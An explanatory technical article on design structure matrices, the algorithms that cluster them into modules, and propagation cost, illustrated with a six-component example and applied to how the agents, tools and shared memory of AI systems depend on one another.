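# Design structure matrices, clustering and propagation cost applied to AI system architectures

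## What a design structure matrix records

A design structure matrix (DSM) is a square table that lists the parts of a system down the side and again across the top, with a mark wherever one part depends on another. Engineers have used DSMs for decades to plan the design of cars, spacecraft and software. They use the marks to work out which parts belong together in a module, how far a change to one part can spread, and which parts depend on each other so closely that they have to be designed together. Many AI systems now also consist of parts, such as several language models, the programs those models can operate, and the files in which they keep notes. Can a record of the connections between these parts show whether the system is many separable parts or one coupled whole?

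Suppose a family asks an AI service to arrange a holiday. The request goes to a planner, which is an agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and memory so that its outputs lead to actions. The planner passes the flights to a second agent, which uses an airline's search service. That service is a tool, an ordinary program that a model can call. Both agents read and write a shared file with the family's dates, budget and a child's nut allergy. Such a file, or a database that does the same job, is a memory store. The system's orchestration graph has a dot for every agent, model, tool and store, and a line for every call, message, read and write. Even in this small case, it is hard to say how many systems there are. Different firms might have built the two agents, but a wrong date in the shared file would still cause both to make mistakes. "One system" can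 also mean several things, such as parts that fail together or parts that engineers must redesign together.

### From a graph to a table

A component is any part of a system that the analyst treats as a single unit, such as a source file in a program, or an agent or the shared file in the holiday service. A dependency is a directed link between two components. A depends on B when a change in B may require or cause a change in A, but B need not depend on A. *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012), a comparison of large programs, counts a dependency when a function in one source file calls a function in another. The calling file depends on the file it calls.

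Dots joined by arrows of this kind make up a directed graph. MacCormack and colleagues use a small one as their example, with six components. A depends on B and C, B depends on D, C depends on E, and E depends on F. If each arrow means "depends on", the graph looks like this:

```
     ┌──> B ──> D
A ───┤
     └──> C ──> E ──> F
```

The DSM holds the same five dependencies, each as a 1; an empty cell counts as 0:

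| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | 1 | 1 | | | |
| **B** | | | | 1 | | |
| **C** | | | | | 1 | |
| **D** | | | | | | |
| **E** | | | | | | 1 |
| **F** | | | | | | |

Row A has a 1 under B and under C, the two components on which A directly depends. Column E has a single 1, in row C, because only C directly depends on E. Rows D and F are empty because those components depend on nothing. Of the 30 cells off the diagonal, five hold a 1. The diagonal is empty because a component's relation to itself carries no information yet. The table also leaves out indirect dependencies. A depends on F through C and E, but row A has no mark under F. Counting these dependencies takes a further calculation.

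The drawing is easier to read than the table with six components, but not with six hundred. In Scientific American's *The Design Structure Matrix*, Tyson Browning, a professor of operations management, compares a large diagram to a plate of spaghetti and meatballs and argues that the matrix stays readable as the system grows. A computer can also multiply and sort a matrix.

In this table and every later matrix, a mark in row A, column B means that A depends on B. Some sources transpose this layout. *Introduction to DSM*, a tutorial on the website of the DSM research community, puts the inputs to a task in that task's column, while the University of Maryland's *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* puts them in the row. Both layouts hold the same information and give the same total for the whole table, but their row totals differ. In the layout used here, the total for row A is the number of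 components that A depends on; in the transposed layout, it is the number of components that depend on A. Anyone comparing published figures for single components therefore has to check the layout first.

Data-flow arrows can be mistaken for dependency arrows. Diagrams of AI systems often draw an arrow from the search tool to the agent that reads its results, but the dependency arrow runs from the agent to the tool. Changes spread against the dependency arrows, so in the six-component example a change to F may disturb E, then C, then A.

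### What a mark can mean

A mark stands for whatever relation the analyst chose to record. The DSM community's page *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)* limits each matrix to one type of dependency among elements of one kind. It gives the example of a change to one component causing a change to another.

The choice of relation affects which components appear separable. The *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* reproduces a matrix, published by Pimmler and Eppinger in 1994, that marks exchanges of material between the 16 components of a car's climate control system. Six components have no marks, including the sensors, the actuators and the air controls. The sensors do exchange signals with the rest of the system, but this matrix leaves signals out. A finding that a component is separable therefore holds only for the relation recorded, and an AI agent that sends no messages is not necessarily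 independent.

The analyst also decides how large a component is, and the same program would produce a different matrix for each choice. MacCormack and colleagues chose source files over directories or single functions, partly because programmers receive their tasks file by file.

A plain mark also gives a trivial dependency the same weight as a vital one. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) reports that in complex design problems, weak dependencies often fill the table and make the whole project look extremely coupled. An analyst who marks every weak influence will find that almost any system looks like one coupled whole. Eppinger and colleagues replaced the marks with numbers for the importance of each dependency. In another version, shown by Browning, each number is the probability that a change in one element causes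 a change in another. Eppinger and colleagues acknowledge that numbers are harder to obtain than marks, and suggest interviewing the engineers or testing.

Eppinger and Browning (2012), in *Design Structure Matrix Methods and Applications*, classify these matrices by what their rows represent. A product matrix lists components. An organisation matrix lists people or teams, with marks for the communication between them, and a process matrix lists tasks, with marks for the information that one task needs from another. Their fourth type combines several of these. An AI system like the holiday one is best treated as a product, because all its parts exist at once, though its agents also divide work as a team does and call one another in a certain order.

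### Where the method came from

The engineer Donald Steward began work on the idea in the early 1960s. In *DSM − Where It's Been − Where It Needs to Go* (2007), he traces it to two sources. One was a calculation for nuclear power plants, in which he started from the ideal distribution of power and worked back to the controls that would produce it. The other was a way of diagramming equations that he credits to Myron Tribus. He described the method in an internal General Electric report in 1968 and in his doctoral thesis in 1973. Three journals rejected it before it was published in 1981.

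That first paper, *The design structure system* (Steward, 1981), addresses circular dependence. An aircraft's wing, for example, has to suit its weight, which itself depends on the wing. Critical-path planning, the standard way to schedule a project, assumes that tasks follow one another without such circles. Steward's matrix showed where the circles were, so that engineers could decide where to start with an estimate and how to repeat the work. Steven Eppinger, Daniel Whitney and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then took up the method. A 2001 review cited about 100 papers on the subject, and Browning's 2016 survey, *Design structure matrix extensions and innovations*, reports more than 1,000 since then.

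### Ordering tasks and grouping components

Steward himself used the matrix to put tasks in order. Eppinger and colleagues work through a project of twelve tasks, A to L. Row D has marks under E, F and L, so D should come after those three. The method swaps rows, and the matching columns, until as many marks as possible lie below the diagonal, where a mark means that a task uses the result of an earlier one. A mark above the diagonal is feedback, which means that a task needs a result that does not exist yet. Someone has to start that task with a guess and may have to redo it.

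They reach the order B, C, A, K, L, J, F, I, E, D, H, G. Feedback remains within two groups, one made up of L, J, F and I and the other of E, D and H. Every task in a group needs the results of the others, directly or through a chain of tasks, so no ordering can remove the feedback. Which tasks fall into each group depends only on the marks, not on the algorithm. A manager could merge each group into a single large task and get a sequence of seven tasks with no feedback between them. Eppinger and colleagues object that this hides the real design problem, since the interdependent tasks are the hard ones. The six-component example has no such group, because all five marks fall below the diagonal when the components are listed as F, E, D, C, B, A.

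The other classic use is to group components into modules, where sequence has no meaning. The analyst reorders the table so that most marks fall inside square blocks along the diagonal. In the climate control system this produces three groups, one each for the air at the front of the car, the refrigerant and the air in the cabin. These groups still interact. The condenser exchanges material with the engine fan in the first group and with the compressor in the second, and the evaporator core links the refrigerant to the blower motor in the third. The boundary of each group is therefore partly a judgement, which clustering algorithms express as an objective function to minimise.

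Engineers can use grouping to look for parts of an AI system that they could separate, and the search for feedback to find parts that they could not.

### Near-decomposability and information hiding

The classic explanation of why a system might fall into groups comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. In 1962 he described a nearly decomposable system, which has strong links inside its parts and weak links between them. He imagined a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours each room is nearly uniform, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature. In the short run each room behaves almost as if the others were absent, and in the long run it responds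 only to their overall temperature, so whether the building counts as one system or several depends partly on the timescale. A matrix of the heat flows has large numbers in blocks along the diagonal and small numbers everywhere else.

Simon described systems whose parts are already weakly linked. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) explained how to design programs with this property. His example is a small program that prints an alphabetical index of lines of text. The conventional design has a module for each processing step: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting, and printing. These modules all rely on the format in which the lines are stored in memory, so changing the format means changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines and the others get characters from it through a fixed set of functions, so only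 that module has to change when the format does. His rule, information hiding, is to list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and to give each module one of them to hide from the others.

Parnas also noticed that the two designs could produce the same running program once assembled. They differ in what people have to rewrite when they change a design decision, and watching the program run would not reveal that difference. This is a problem for anyone who starts from an orchestration graph, because its lines show what passes between components while the system runs. The flight agent and the planner may exchange messages often, but a programmer might still be able to rewrite the planner from scratch without changing the flight agent.

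## How clustering algorithms group components into modules

Six components can be sorted into groups in 203 ways, and seventeen in about 83 billion. A program cannot check every grouping of a large system, so it needs a formula to score groupings and a search method to find ones that score well. Engineers who work with DSMs mostly minimise a cost function, while network scientists mostly maximise modularity Q. Both methods can return tidy groups even when the system has no modules.

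### A cost for every grouping

The cost-based method took shape over about a decade. In 1994 Pimmler and Eppinger showed how to score the strength of each interaction between components. Idicula then wrote a program in which groups "bid" for tasks, and Fernandez adapted it in 1998 to decide which design teams should sit together. Thebeau (2001), in the master's thesis *Knowledge Management of System Interfaces and Interactions for Product Development Processes*, applied Fernandez's version to an elevator with 61 elements. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, brought the method to source code, to compare Linux with the Mozilla web browser. Milev, Muegge and Weiss (2009), in *Design Evolution of an Open Source Project Using an Improved Modularity Metric*, built on that work and kept its main settings. Their program works like this:

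1. Set the buses apart. A bus is a component that a large share of the others use, such as a file of error messages.
2. Put every other component in a group of its own.
3. Pick a component at random and calculate a bid from each group.
4. Move the component to the highest bidder if the move lowers the total cost. Otherwise leave it where it is.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and stop after a set number of picks without an improvement. Milev and colleagues set this number equal to the number of components.

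The total, called the clustered cost, adds up a charge for each dependency of a component i on a component j:

```
charge = 1      if j is a bus
         n^λ    if i and j are in the same group, which has n components
         N^λ    if i and j are in different groups, in a system of N components
```

In a matrix with numbers instead of marks, each charge is multiplied by the strength of the dependency. A group's bid is the amount by which the total would fall if the component joined it:

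```
bid = total cost now − total cost if the component joins the group
```

In the earlier six-component example, A depends on B and C, B on D, C on E, and E on F. With λ = 2 and no buses, the cost starts at 180, because all five dependencies cross between groups and each costs 6² = 36. If the program picks A first, B's bid is 32, because A joining B would make their dependency internal to a group of two and reduce its cost from 36 to 4. C's bid is also 32, and the bids of D, E and F are 0. If the program breaks the tie in favor of B, the total cost falls to 148.

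The program picks D next. Joining A and B would cut the charge for B's dependency on D from 36 to 9 but raise the charge for A's dependency on B from 4 to 9, because the group would be larger. The bid is therefore 22, and D joins, which lowers the total to 126. F then joins E, which lowers the total to 94. When the program picks C, the bid from ABD is 6 and the bid from EF is 22, so C joins EF. This brings the total to 72, the lowest possible.

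If A had joined C instead, B would then have joined D, and F would have joined E, leaving the pairs AC, BD and EF at a cost of 84. Any single move from there raises the cost to at least 94, so the program stops, although a grouping with a lower cost is only two moves away.

Fernandez's remedy was simulated annealing. At random intervals, the program deliberately takes the second-highest bid or accepts a move that does not lower the cost. Thebeau found that most runs then ended at a higher cost than they had reached earlier, and modified the program to save the best grouping found so far.

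### The choices that decide the groups

The user has to choose λ, and in the six-component example that choice determines the grouping. With λ = 1, each dependency within a group adds the group's size to the total, and each dependency between groups adds 6. The groups ABD and CEF have four internal dependencies and one between them, which total 4 × 3 + 6 = 18. The pairs have three internal dependencies and two between groups, which also total 3 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 18.

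| Grouping | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABD, CEF | 9.38 | 18 | 72 |
| AC, BD, EF | 9.14 | 18 | 84 |

Every column shows the same system; only the penalty for large groups differs, and this changes the optimal grouping. Milev and colleagues acknowledge that no value of λ is correct. They use 2, as the 2006 paper does, reasoning that the number of possible interactions in a group grows as a power of its size. Thebeau kept Fernandez's default of 1.

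The older programs need more settings, because their bids do not measure the change in cost. In Thebeau's version, a group's bid is the total strength of its links with the component, raised to one power, divided by the size of the group, raised to another:

```
bid = (strength of links with the group)^p / (size of the group)^q
```

With the default values, p = 1 and q = 0, one group contained about a third of the elevator. Thebeau wanted groups of about 6 to 10 elements and found by trial and error that p = 4 and q = 1 gave better results. Thebeau also checked whether each group had an obvious name. One early group, which contained the power supply, the building structure, the safety system and the hallway fixtures, did not. Judging groups by size and name is sensible when designing an elevator, but it means that the engineer's idea of a good module helped to produce the modules, so they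 are not independent evidence that the elevator is modular.

The threshold for buses matters just as much. Milev and colleagues treat a component as a bus if at least 10% of the others depend on it, and report that higher thresholds made little difference to their groups. Their systems had hundreds of components. In the six-component example, a single dependent is 17% of the system, so every component except A would count as a bus, leaving nothing to cluster and a total cost of 5. The same problem would arise in a small AI system. Setting buses apart can also make a system look more separable than it is. If the shared file in the holiday service counted as a bus, each agent's dependency on it would add only 1 to the clustered cost, however much the agents relied on it.

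Clustered cost also grows with the size of the system, so MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin had to compare versions of Linux and Mozilla with similar numbers of files. Milev and colleagues instead divide the total by the cost of a system in which every component depends on every other and each is in its own cluster. For λ = 2 that cost is N⁴, which gives the six-component example a relative cost of 72/1,296, or 0.056. However, dividing by N⁴ tends to give large systems a low relative cost just because of their size if each component has only a few dependencies. If two unconnected copies of the example are treated as one system, the relative cost falls to 360/20,736, or 0.017, although neither copy has become more modular.

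Researchers can test a clustering algorithm by comparing its groups with ones that people made. Damásio, Bittencourt and Guerrero (2017), in *Recovery of Architecture Module Views using an Optimized Algorithm*, ran Fernandez's bidding algorithm and three others on fifteen Java programs with between 23 and 967 components. They counted the moves and merges needed to turn each result into the developers' own packages, and checked how many components ended up in groups of a reasonable size, between 5 and 20. Fernandez's algorithm did better than two of the others but worse than k-means, a standard method that needs the number of groups set in advance. It also took around a week on a program with about 1,000 components, until Damásio and colleagues stopped recalculating the whole cost after every move.

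Developers' packages are an imperfect standard, since programmers may group code by topic or habit, but the comparison at least uses information that was not in the cost formula.

### Modularity Q

Modularity Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004 for networks of all kinds, has no λ to choose. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if the links were placed at random with the same number per component:

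```
Q = sum over all groups of [ L/m − (K/2m)² ]
```

Here m is the number of links in the system, L is the number inside the group, and K is the number of link ends attached to the group's components. Each link has two ends, so if all 2m ends were paired at random, the chance that both ends of a link landed in the group would be about (K/2m)².

If we ignore direction, the example has five links and ten ends. ABD and CEF together contain four of the links and have five ends each, so Q = 4/5 − (5/10)² − (5/10)² = 0.30. The pairs AC, BD and EF together contain three. AC has four ends and the other two have three each, so Q = 3/5 − 0.16 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.26. By this measure ABD and CEF are the better modules.

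A DSM does record direction, though, and Leicht and Newman published a directed form in 2008:

```
Q = sum over all groups of [ L/m − (K_out × K_in)/m² ]
```

K_out is the sum of the row totals for the group's components, and K_in is the sum of their column totals. ABD has three outgoing dependencies and two incoming ones, and CEF has two outgoing and three incoming, so Q is 4/5 − 12/25 = 0.32. For the pairs, Q is 3/5 − 7/25 = 0.32. The two groupings now score the same, so the earlier preference for ABD and CEF depended on ignoring the direction of the dependencies.

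Programs that search for a high Q work much like the bidding algorithm. The Louvain algorithm, which Blondel and colleagues published in 2008, starts with every component alone and moves each one to the neighbouring group that raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single component and repeats the process, so that whole groups can merge. It can still stop before reaching the highest Q. If it first forms the pairs AC, BD and EF, no single move or merger raises Q, and it stops at 0.26.

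In 2019, Traag, Waltman and van Eck found a more serious defect in Louvain. It sometimes returns groups that are internally disconnected, because a component that held a group together can later move to another group. In their tests, up to 16% of groups were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a step that may split each group before merging, and guarantees that every group is connected. Neither algorithm guarantees the highest possible Q.

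### Why a high Q is weak evidence of modules

In 2004 Clauset, Newman and Moore suggested that a Q above about 0.3 usually indicates significant structure, and this became a common rule of thumb. But a system can pass this threshold even when no part of it is more tightly connected than any other. The six-component example is a line (D, B, A, C, E, F) if direction is ignored, and its Q is 0.30, or 0.32 with direction. A line of seven components passes the threshold even without direction, and a line of a hundred, cut into ten groups of ten, has a Q of 0.81.

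Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in 2004 that random graphs can also have a high Q. Q compares a grouping with the average result of placing links at random, but the algorithm picks the best of a vast number of groupings, and even a random graph has some clumps for it to find. The usual remedy is to shuffle the links while keeping the number per component, search for the best Q in each shuffled network, and check whether the real system has a higher Q.

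This comparison is easy for the example because, apart from the line, only two arrangements of six components give two of them one link and four of them two links. One is a linked pair and a separate ring of four, with a best Q of 0.32. The other is a row of three and a separate triangle, with a best Q of 0.48. The line reaches the 0.3 mark but fails the comparison because it has the lowest score of the three arrangements.

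Fortunato and Barthélemy identified a different fault in 2007, the resolution limit. Maximising Q can merge small modules that are obviously separate. For example, 30 groups of five components might be arranged in a ring, with every component linked to all the others in its group and a single link joining each group to the next. Treating each group as a module gives Q = 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888. With fewer than 22 groups, keeping them separate would score higher. Whether two groups count as one module therefore depends on how large the rest of the system is.

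Clustered cost has the same weakness, because the charge for a crossing dependency rises with N. Suppose an engineer expands the six-component example to N = 13 by adding seven components that have no dependencies. With λ = 2, the groups ABD and CEF now cost 36 + 13² = 205, while putting all six components in one group costs 180, so minimizing the cost merges the two modules even though neither is connected to the new components.

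In 2006 Reichardt and Bornholdt partly remedied the problem with Q by multiplying the expected share by a number γ. Values above 1 produce smaller groups. In the undirected example, the pairs score higher than ABD and CEF once γ exceeds 1.25, so the result again depends on a parameter the user chooses. Lancichinetti and Fortunato added in 2011 that when modules differ greatly in size, a single γ may split the large ones while still merging the small ones. An analyst can try a range of values and look for groups that persist, which is more informative than using any one value.

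Good, de Montjoye and Clauset raised a third objection in 2010. Very different groupings can have almost the same Q, so the one that a program returns may depend heavily on chance. In the line of a hundred, moving all nine cuts five places along changes half the members of most groups but lowers Q only from 0.809 to 0.804. One response is to run the search many times and group only the components that repeatedly end up together, which takes little extra computing time for a system of a few dozen parts. The objection is also a reason to distrust any single diagram of a system's modules, however clean its blocks look. Cyclic groups, such as the two sets of mutually dependent tasks in the twelve-task project, do not have this problem.

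### Description length

Another family of methods is based on finding the grouping that allows the shortest complete description of the dependencies in the matrix. Yu, Yassine and Goldberg applied this idea to DSMs in 2007. In their scheme, a group is shorthand for "all of these components depend on each other", and the description lists every exception.

Naming one of six components takes about 2.6 bits. A group takes 2.6 bits for its size and another 2.6 for each member. An exception takes about 6.2 bits, for two names and one bit for its type. ABD and CEF need nine exceptions, which brings the full description to about 76 bits. Eight of these are dependencies that the shorthand implies but the system lacks, and the ninth is a dependency between the groups. The pairs need five exceptions and take 54 bits. Listing the five dependencies without groups takes 31 bits.

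The best answer for the line is therefore that it has no modules, a result that neither Q nor the clustered cost gave. But this result depends on the code, which suits densely connected groups. A code with a shorthand for chains would describe the same system differently.

### Language models as optimisers

All these programs ignore what the components are. An engineer who sees "fuel pump" and "fuel tank" in a matrix can guess that they belong together. Researchers have recently tested whether a language model can use this kind of knowledge.

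Jiang, Xie and Luo (2025), in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization of Design Structure Matrix*, began with ordering. In each round, a language model receives the dependencies, descriptions of the elements, and the best earlier orders plus some randomly chosen ones, all with their scores. It proposes a new order, and ordinary code checks that no element is missing and scores the order by counting the marks on the feedback side of the diagonal. The four test cases had 12 to 17 elements and came from published studies: the conceptual design of an uncrewed combat aircraft at Boeing, a Kodak microfilm cartridge, a heat exchanger and a car's brakes. The method found better orders in fewer steps than the conventional algorithms in the comparison. Including descriptions of the elements improved the results with every language model tested.

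Grouping was less straightforward. In *Design Structure Matrix Modularization with Large Language Models*, Jiang and Luo (2026) tested language models on the same four systems and a helicopter with 19 components and 109 dependencies. The models' task was to minimise Thebeau's cost, with the exponent set to 1. In half the trials they received each element's name and a sentence about its function, and in the other half only labels such as N1 and N2. Jiang and Luo ran ten trials of 30 rounds for each combination of model, system and condition. Their benchmark was the lowest cost that simulated annealing found in 10,000 random starts.

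Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. Without names it matched the benchmark for the helicopter in all ten trials, and with names in none. Jiang and Luo conclude that domain knowledge consistently harms grouping in the more complex cases, but their average costs for the two largest systems are mixed:

| Model | Heat exchanger, labels only | Heat exchanger, names | Helicopter, labels only | Helicopter, names |
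|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 412.0 | 433.8 | 1,371.0 | 1,420.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 457.9 | 448.0 | 1,481.1 | 1,391.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 483.0 | 441.8 | 1,406.9 | 1,543.8 |

The benchmarks were 407 for the heat exchanger and 1,371 for the helicopter. Names raised the cost in three of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. Across all five systems, they raised it in ten of fifteen comparisons, often by less than 1%. Names seem to have worsened Claude's results on the two large systems, but "consistently" is too strong a word for their effect across the three models.

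Jiang and Luo suggest that a model given the component names groups components by function, while the cost formula counts only dependencies. Ordering tasks is different, because an engineer's sense of what comes first already tends to reduce feedback. This explanation is plausible, and they present it as a hypothesis to test. "Harm" here means only that the model did worse by the formula. An engineer might still prefer the functional groups, and the study did not ask any engineers.

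The helicopter results include another case of near-equal optima. Claude's groupings had exactly the same cost as the benchmark, but kept about 68% of the total dependency strength inside groups, compared with 51% for the benchmark. Even a perfect search for the lowest cost would not have identified which grouping shows the helicopter's modules.

Further trials, all with Claude on the combat aircraft, tested the effect of removing parts of the prompt. Removing the cost formula made no measurable difference, so the model was probably inferring the goal from the scored examples. Removing the direction of the dependencies made the results clearly worse, which is odd because a dependency has the same cost in either direction. Perhaps the undirected list made it harder to see which pairs of elements depended on each other both ways and so cost twice as much to separate.

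## How propagation cost is computed and what distorts it

Clustering algorithms mostly use direct dependencies, but a change can also spread through a chain of them, as from F to A in the six-component example. Propagation cost is the average share of a system that a change to one component could reach, either directly or through a chain. It is calculated from a second table, the visibility matrix.

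### The visibility matrix

Multiplying a DSM by itself finds the chains of two links. The entry in row A, column E of the product is the sum, over every component k, of the A–k entry times the k–E entry. Each term is 1 only if A depends on k and k depends on E, which in this example is true only of C. The squared matrix also has a 1 for A to D and for C to F. The cube has a single nonzero entry, for the three-link chain from A to F, and the fourth power is all zeros because there are no four-link chains.

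Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, add the DSM and its powers together and then add the identity matrix, which has a 1 in every diagonal cell, on the grounds that a change to a component always affects that component. They then set every positive entry to 1, because the question is whether a chain exists and not how many there are. With totals added, the result for the example is:

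| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fan-in** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

Mathematicians call this the transitive closure of the DSM. Warshall's algorithm, which Baldwin and colleagues mention as one option, finds it without computing any matrix powers. For each component k in turn, it checks every pair i and j, and marks the pair if i already reaches k and k already reaches j. With n components that takes n³ checks, which is 216 for the example and a billion for a program of a thousand files. A modern computer does a billion in seconds, so the computing time is negligible for an AI system with a few dozen agents and tools.

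### Fan-in, fan-out and the average

The total of a row is the component's fan-out visibility, the number of components it depends on directly or indirectly. The total of a column is its fan-in visibility, the number that depend on it directly or indirectly. Both counts include the component itself. F has a fan-out of 1 and a fan-in of 4, so it relies on no other component, but a change to it could reach two-thirds of the system. A is the reverse, since it relies on other components but none rely on it. Analysts also use these two numbers to find cyclic groups, since all members of a group have the same fan-in and fan-out.

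Propagation cost is the share of the visibility matrix that holds a 1:

```
propagation cost = sum of all fan-in values / N²
                 = 15 / 36
                 = 42%
```

The fan-out values add up to the same total. In the example, a change to a randomly chosen component could reach an average of 2.5 of the six components (42%), including the one that changed. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin called this measure "change cost" in the 2004 working paper that preceded their comparison of Linux and Mozilla.

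The diagonal inflates the figure for small systems. Six components with no dependencies have a propagation cost of 17%, and five have 20%. Without the diagonal, the example's propagation cost would be 9 out of 30, or 30%. In a program with a thousand files, the diagonal contributes only 0.1%, so figures from large codebases are a poor guide to a system of five or six agents.

### What one extra link can do

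If a programmer edits F so that it depends on A, the new dependency creates a cycle, because A already depends on F through C and E. A, C, E and F now reach one another, and through A they also reach B and D, so each of the four has a fan-out of 6. B still reaches only itself and D, and D reaches only itself. The total is 24 + 2 + 1 = 27 of 36 entries, so adding this sixth dependency raises the propagation cost from 42% to 75%.

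The reason is that when a component i comes to depend on j, everything that reaches i can now also reach everything that j reaches. The new link therefore accounts for as many entries as the fan-in of i times the fan-out of j, minus those that were already 1. For F and A that is 4 × 6 = 24, of which 12 were already there. Other links added to the original example do much less:

| New dependency | Entries | Propagation cost |
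|---|---|---|
| A on F | 15 | 42% |
| D on B | 16 | 44% |
| F on D | 18 | 50% |
| F on A | 27 | 75% |

Making D depend on B also closes a cycle but adds only one entry, so a cycle alone isn't enough to raise propagation cost much. The damaging links run from a component that many others use to one that uses many others, such as a link from a low-level utilities file back to the main program. An engineer can use the same arithmetic to look for the link whose removal would lower propagation cost most.

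### Links that do not always transmit

A dependency only means that a change *may* spread, but the visibility matrix treats "may" as "will" at every step. To see how much this matters, suppose instead that each link passes a change on with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The expected share of the system that a change reaches is then:

| Chance that a link passes a change on | Original example | With F on A |
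|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 75% |
| 90% | 38% | 63% |
| 50% | 26% | 32% |
| 30% | 22% | 24% |

If half of all changes cross each link, closing the cycle adds about 6 percentage points instead of 33. If 30% do, it adds 2. The jump to 75% reflects how far changes could spread, and is a poor guide to a typical change unless nearly every change crosses nearly every link. In AI systems, the corresponding rate is how often an agent passes on another agent's error, which researchers can measure.

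Clarkson, Simons and Eckert dealt with this problem in *Predicting Change Propagation in Complex Design* (2004), which grew out of work with Westland Helicopters. In their change prediction method, engineers estimate two numbers for each dependency. The likelihood is the chance that a redesign of one component forces a redesign of the other, and the impact is the share of the second component's design work that engineers would then have to redo. The method multiplies likelihoods along a chain and combines separate routes as though they were independent.

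Suppose A depends on B and C, both of those depend on D, and every likelihood is 0.5. A change to D reaches A through B with probability 0.25, and through C with the same probability. The chance that it arrives by at least one route is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44, whereas the visibility matrix would have a 1. If a change arriving through B would mean redoing 10% of the work on A, and a change arriving through C would mean redoing 80%, the risks of the two routes are 0.025 and 0.2, which combine in the same way to give 0.22.

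This method requires a lot of judgement, since every dependency needs two estimates and a system of twenty components can have up to 380 dependencies. The assumption of independent routes is also doubtful, because a drastic change to D would probably spread through both B and C. The literature review *Software Architecture Metrics* (2019) describes two similar tables proposed by software researchers. One gives the probability that a change will spread between each pair of components, and the other gives the probability that an error will. These probabilities measure different things, because a programmer can redesign a component without changing its outputs, and a component can produce a damaging wrong output without having been redesigned.

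### Repeated links and long chains

Like a plain DSM, the visibility matrix does not distinguish trivial links from vital ones. The propagation cost of the example is 75% even if F uses A only to print its name in a log file. An analyst who omits that link as trivial will get 42%.

Benkoczi, Gaur and colleagues (2018), in *A Design Structure Matrix Approach for Measuring Co-Change-Modularity of Software Products*, object that propagation cost gives the same weight to one call as to many, and to a long chain as to a direct link. They compare three systems of five components. The first is a chain in which A depends on B, B on C, C on D and D on E. In the second, each component depends directly on every later one, which takes ten links instead of four. Both have a propagation cost of 60%, because 15 of the 25 entries in their visibility matrices are ones. The third is the chain with an added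 link from E back to A, which raises the propagation cost to 100%.

Their remedy is the matrix exponential, which adds up the powers of the DSM but shrinks the later ones:

```
e^M = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + M⁴/24 + ...
```

A chain of two links counts half as much as a direct link, a chain of three a sixth, and so on. Unlike the visibility matrix, this version counts how many chains there are. The weighted totals are 29.6 for the chain, 56.7 for the system with ten links and 36.9 for the cycle. With this weighting, closing the cycle adds 25% to the total instead of 67%. In the six-component example, F's dependency on A adds 29% instead of 80%.

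The weighted total is useful for comparing how many routes a change can take, but not for finding parts that engineers must design together. The system with ten links has a higher total than the cycle, even though it has no cycles and engineers could design its components one after another, from E to A. In the cycle, every component depends on every other. The weighted total also has no maximum, so it can't be read as a share of the system.

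Benkoczi and colleagues changed the links as well. Function calls miss hidden dependencies, such as two files that must follow the same convention although neither calls the other. They therefore filled each cell with the number of times in one year that programmers had committed the two files together, meaning in the same saved set of changes. They applied this to 25 years of Octave, a program for numerical computing, and found that the weighted cost was low around 2001, when its main developer was mostly doing maintenance, and rose once many others joined.

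Much of that rise reflects growth in the number of files. Each matrix was divided by its largest column total to keep the numbers manageable, so no row can add up to more than 1. The weighted cost of n files must then lie between n and about 2.72n, however the files are connected. For one group of Octave files, the weighted cost rose from 121 in 2001 to 4,123 in 2008, a factor of 34. Changes in structure can explain a factor of at most 2.72, so the number of files being worked on must have grown at least twelvefold. Commit counts also don't show the direction of a dependency, and they require a history of changes, which a newly assembled system doesn't have.

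### The size of a component

None of these weights helps with the choice of component. Suppose the six components are functions, and a programmer stores two of them in the same file. An analyst who works with files now has five components. If the file holds A and C, 11 of the 25 entries are 1 and the propagation cost is 44%. If it holds A and F, the cost is 72%, because the chain from A through C and E to F now ends in the file where it began, creating a cycle that doesn't exist among the functions. At a coarser level, with ABD and CEF as the two components, there is a single dependency, and the cost is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

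Moving functions between files can change the file-level propagation cost even when the functions and their calls stay the same. A figure of 72% can therefore mean that a system is tightly coupled, or only that someone has put unrelated functions in the same file. The file-level figure might still be the right one if two programmers can't easily edit the same file at once, but it then describes the programmers' work more than the program.

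### The size of the system

Like relative clustered cost, propagation cost falls when analysts count two unconnected copies of the six-component example as one system. It halves to 30 of 144 entries, or 21%, although a change still reaches 2.5 components on average. Baldwin and colleagues advise analysts to check first that all components belong to one connected network, but the figure can also drop in a connected system. If a program grows by adding features with only a few links to the rest, its propagation cost will keep falling.

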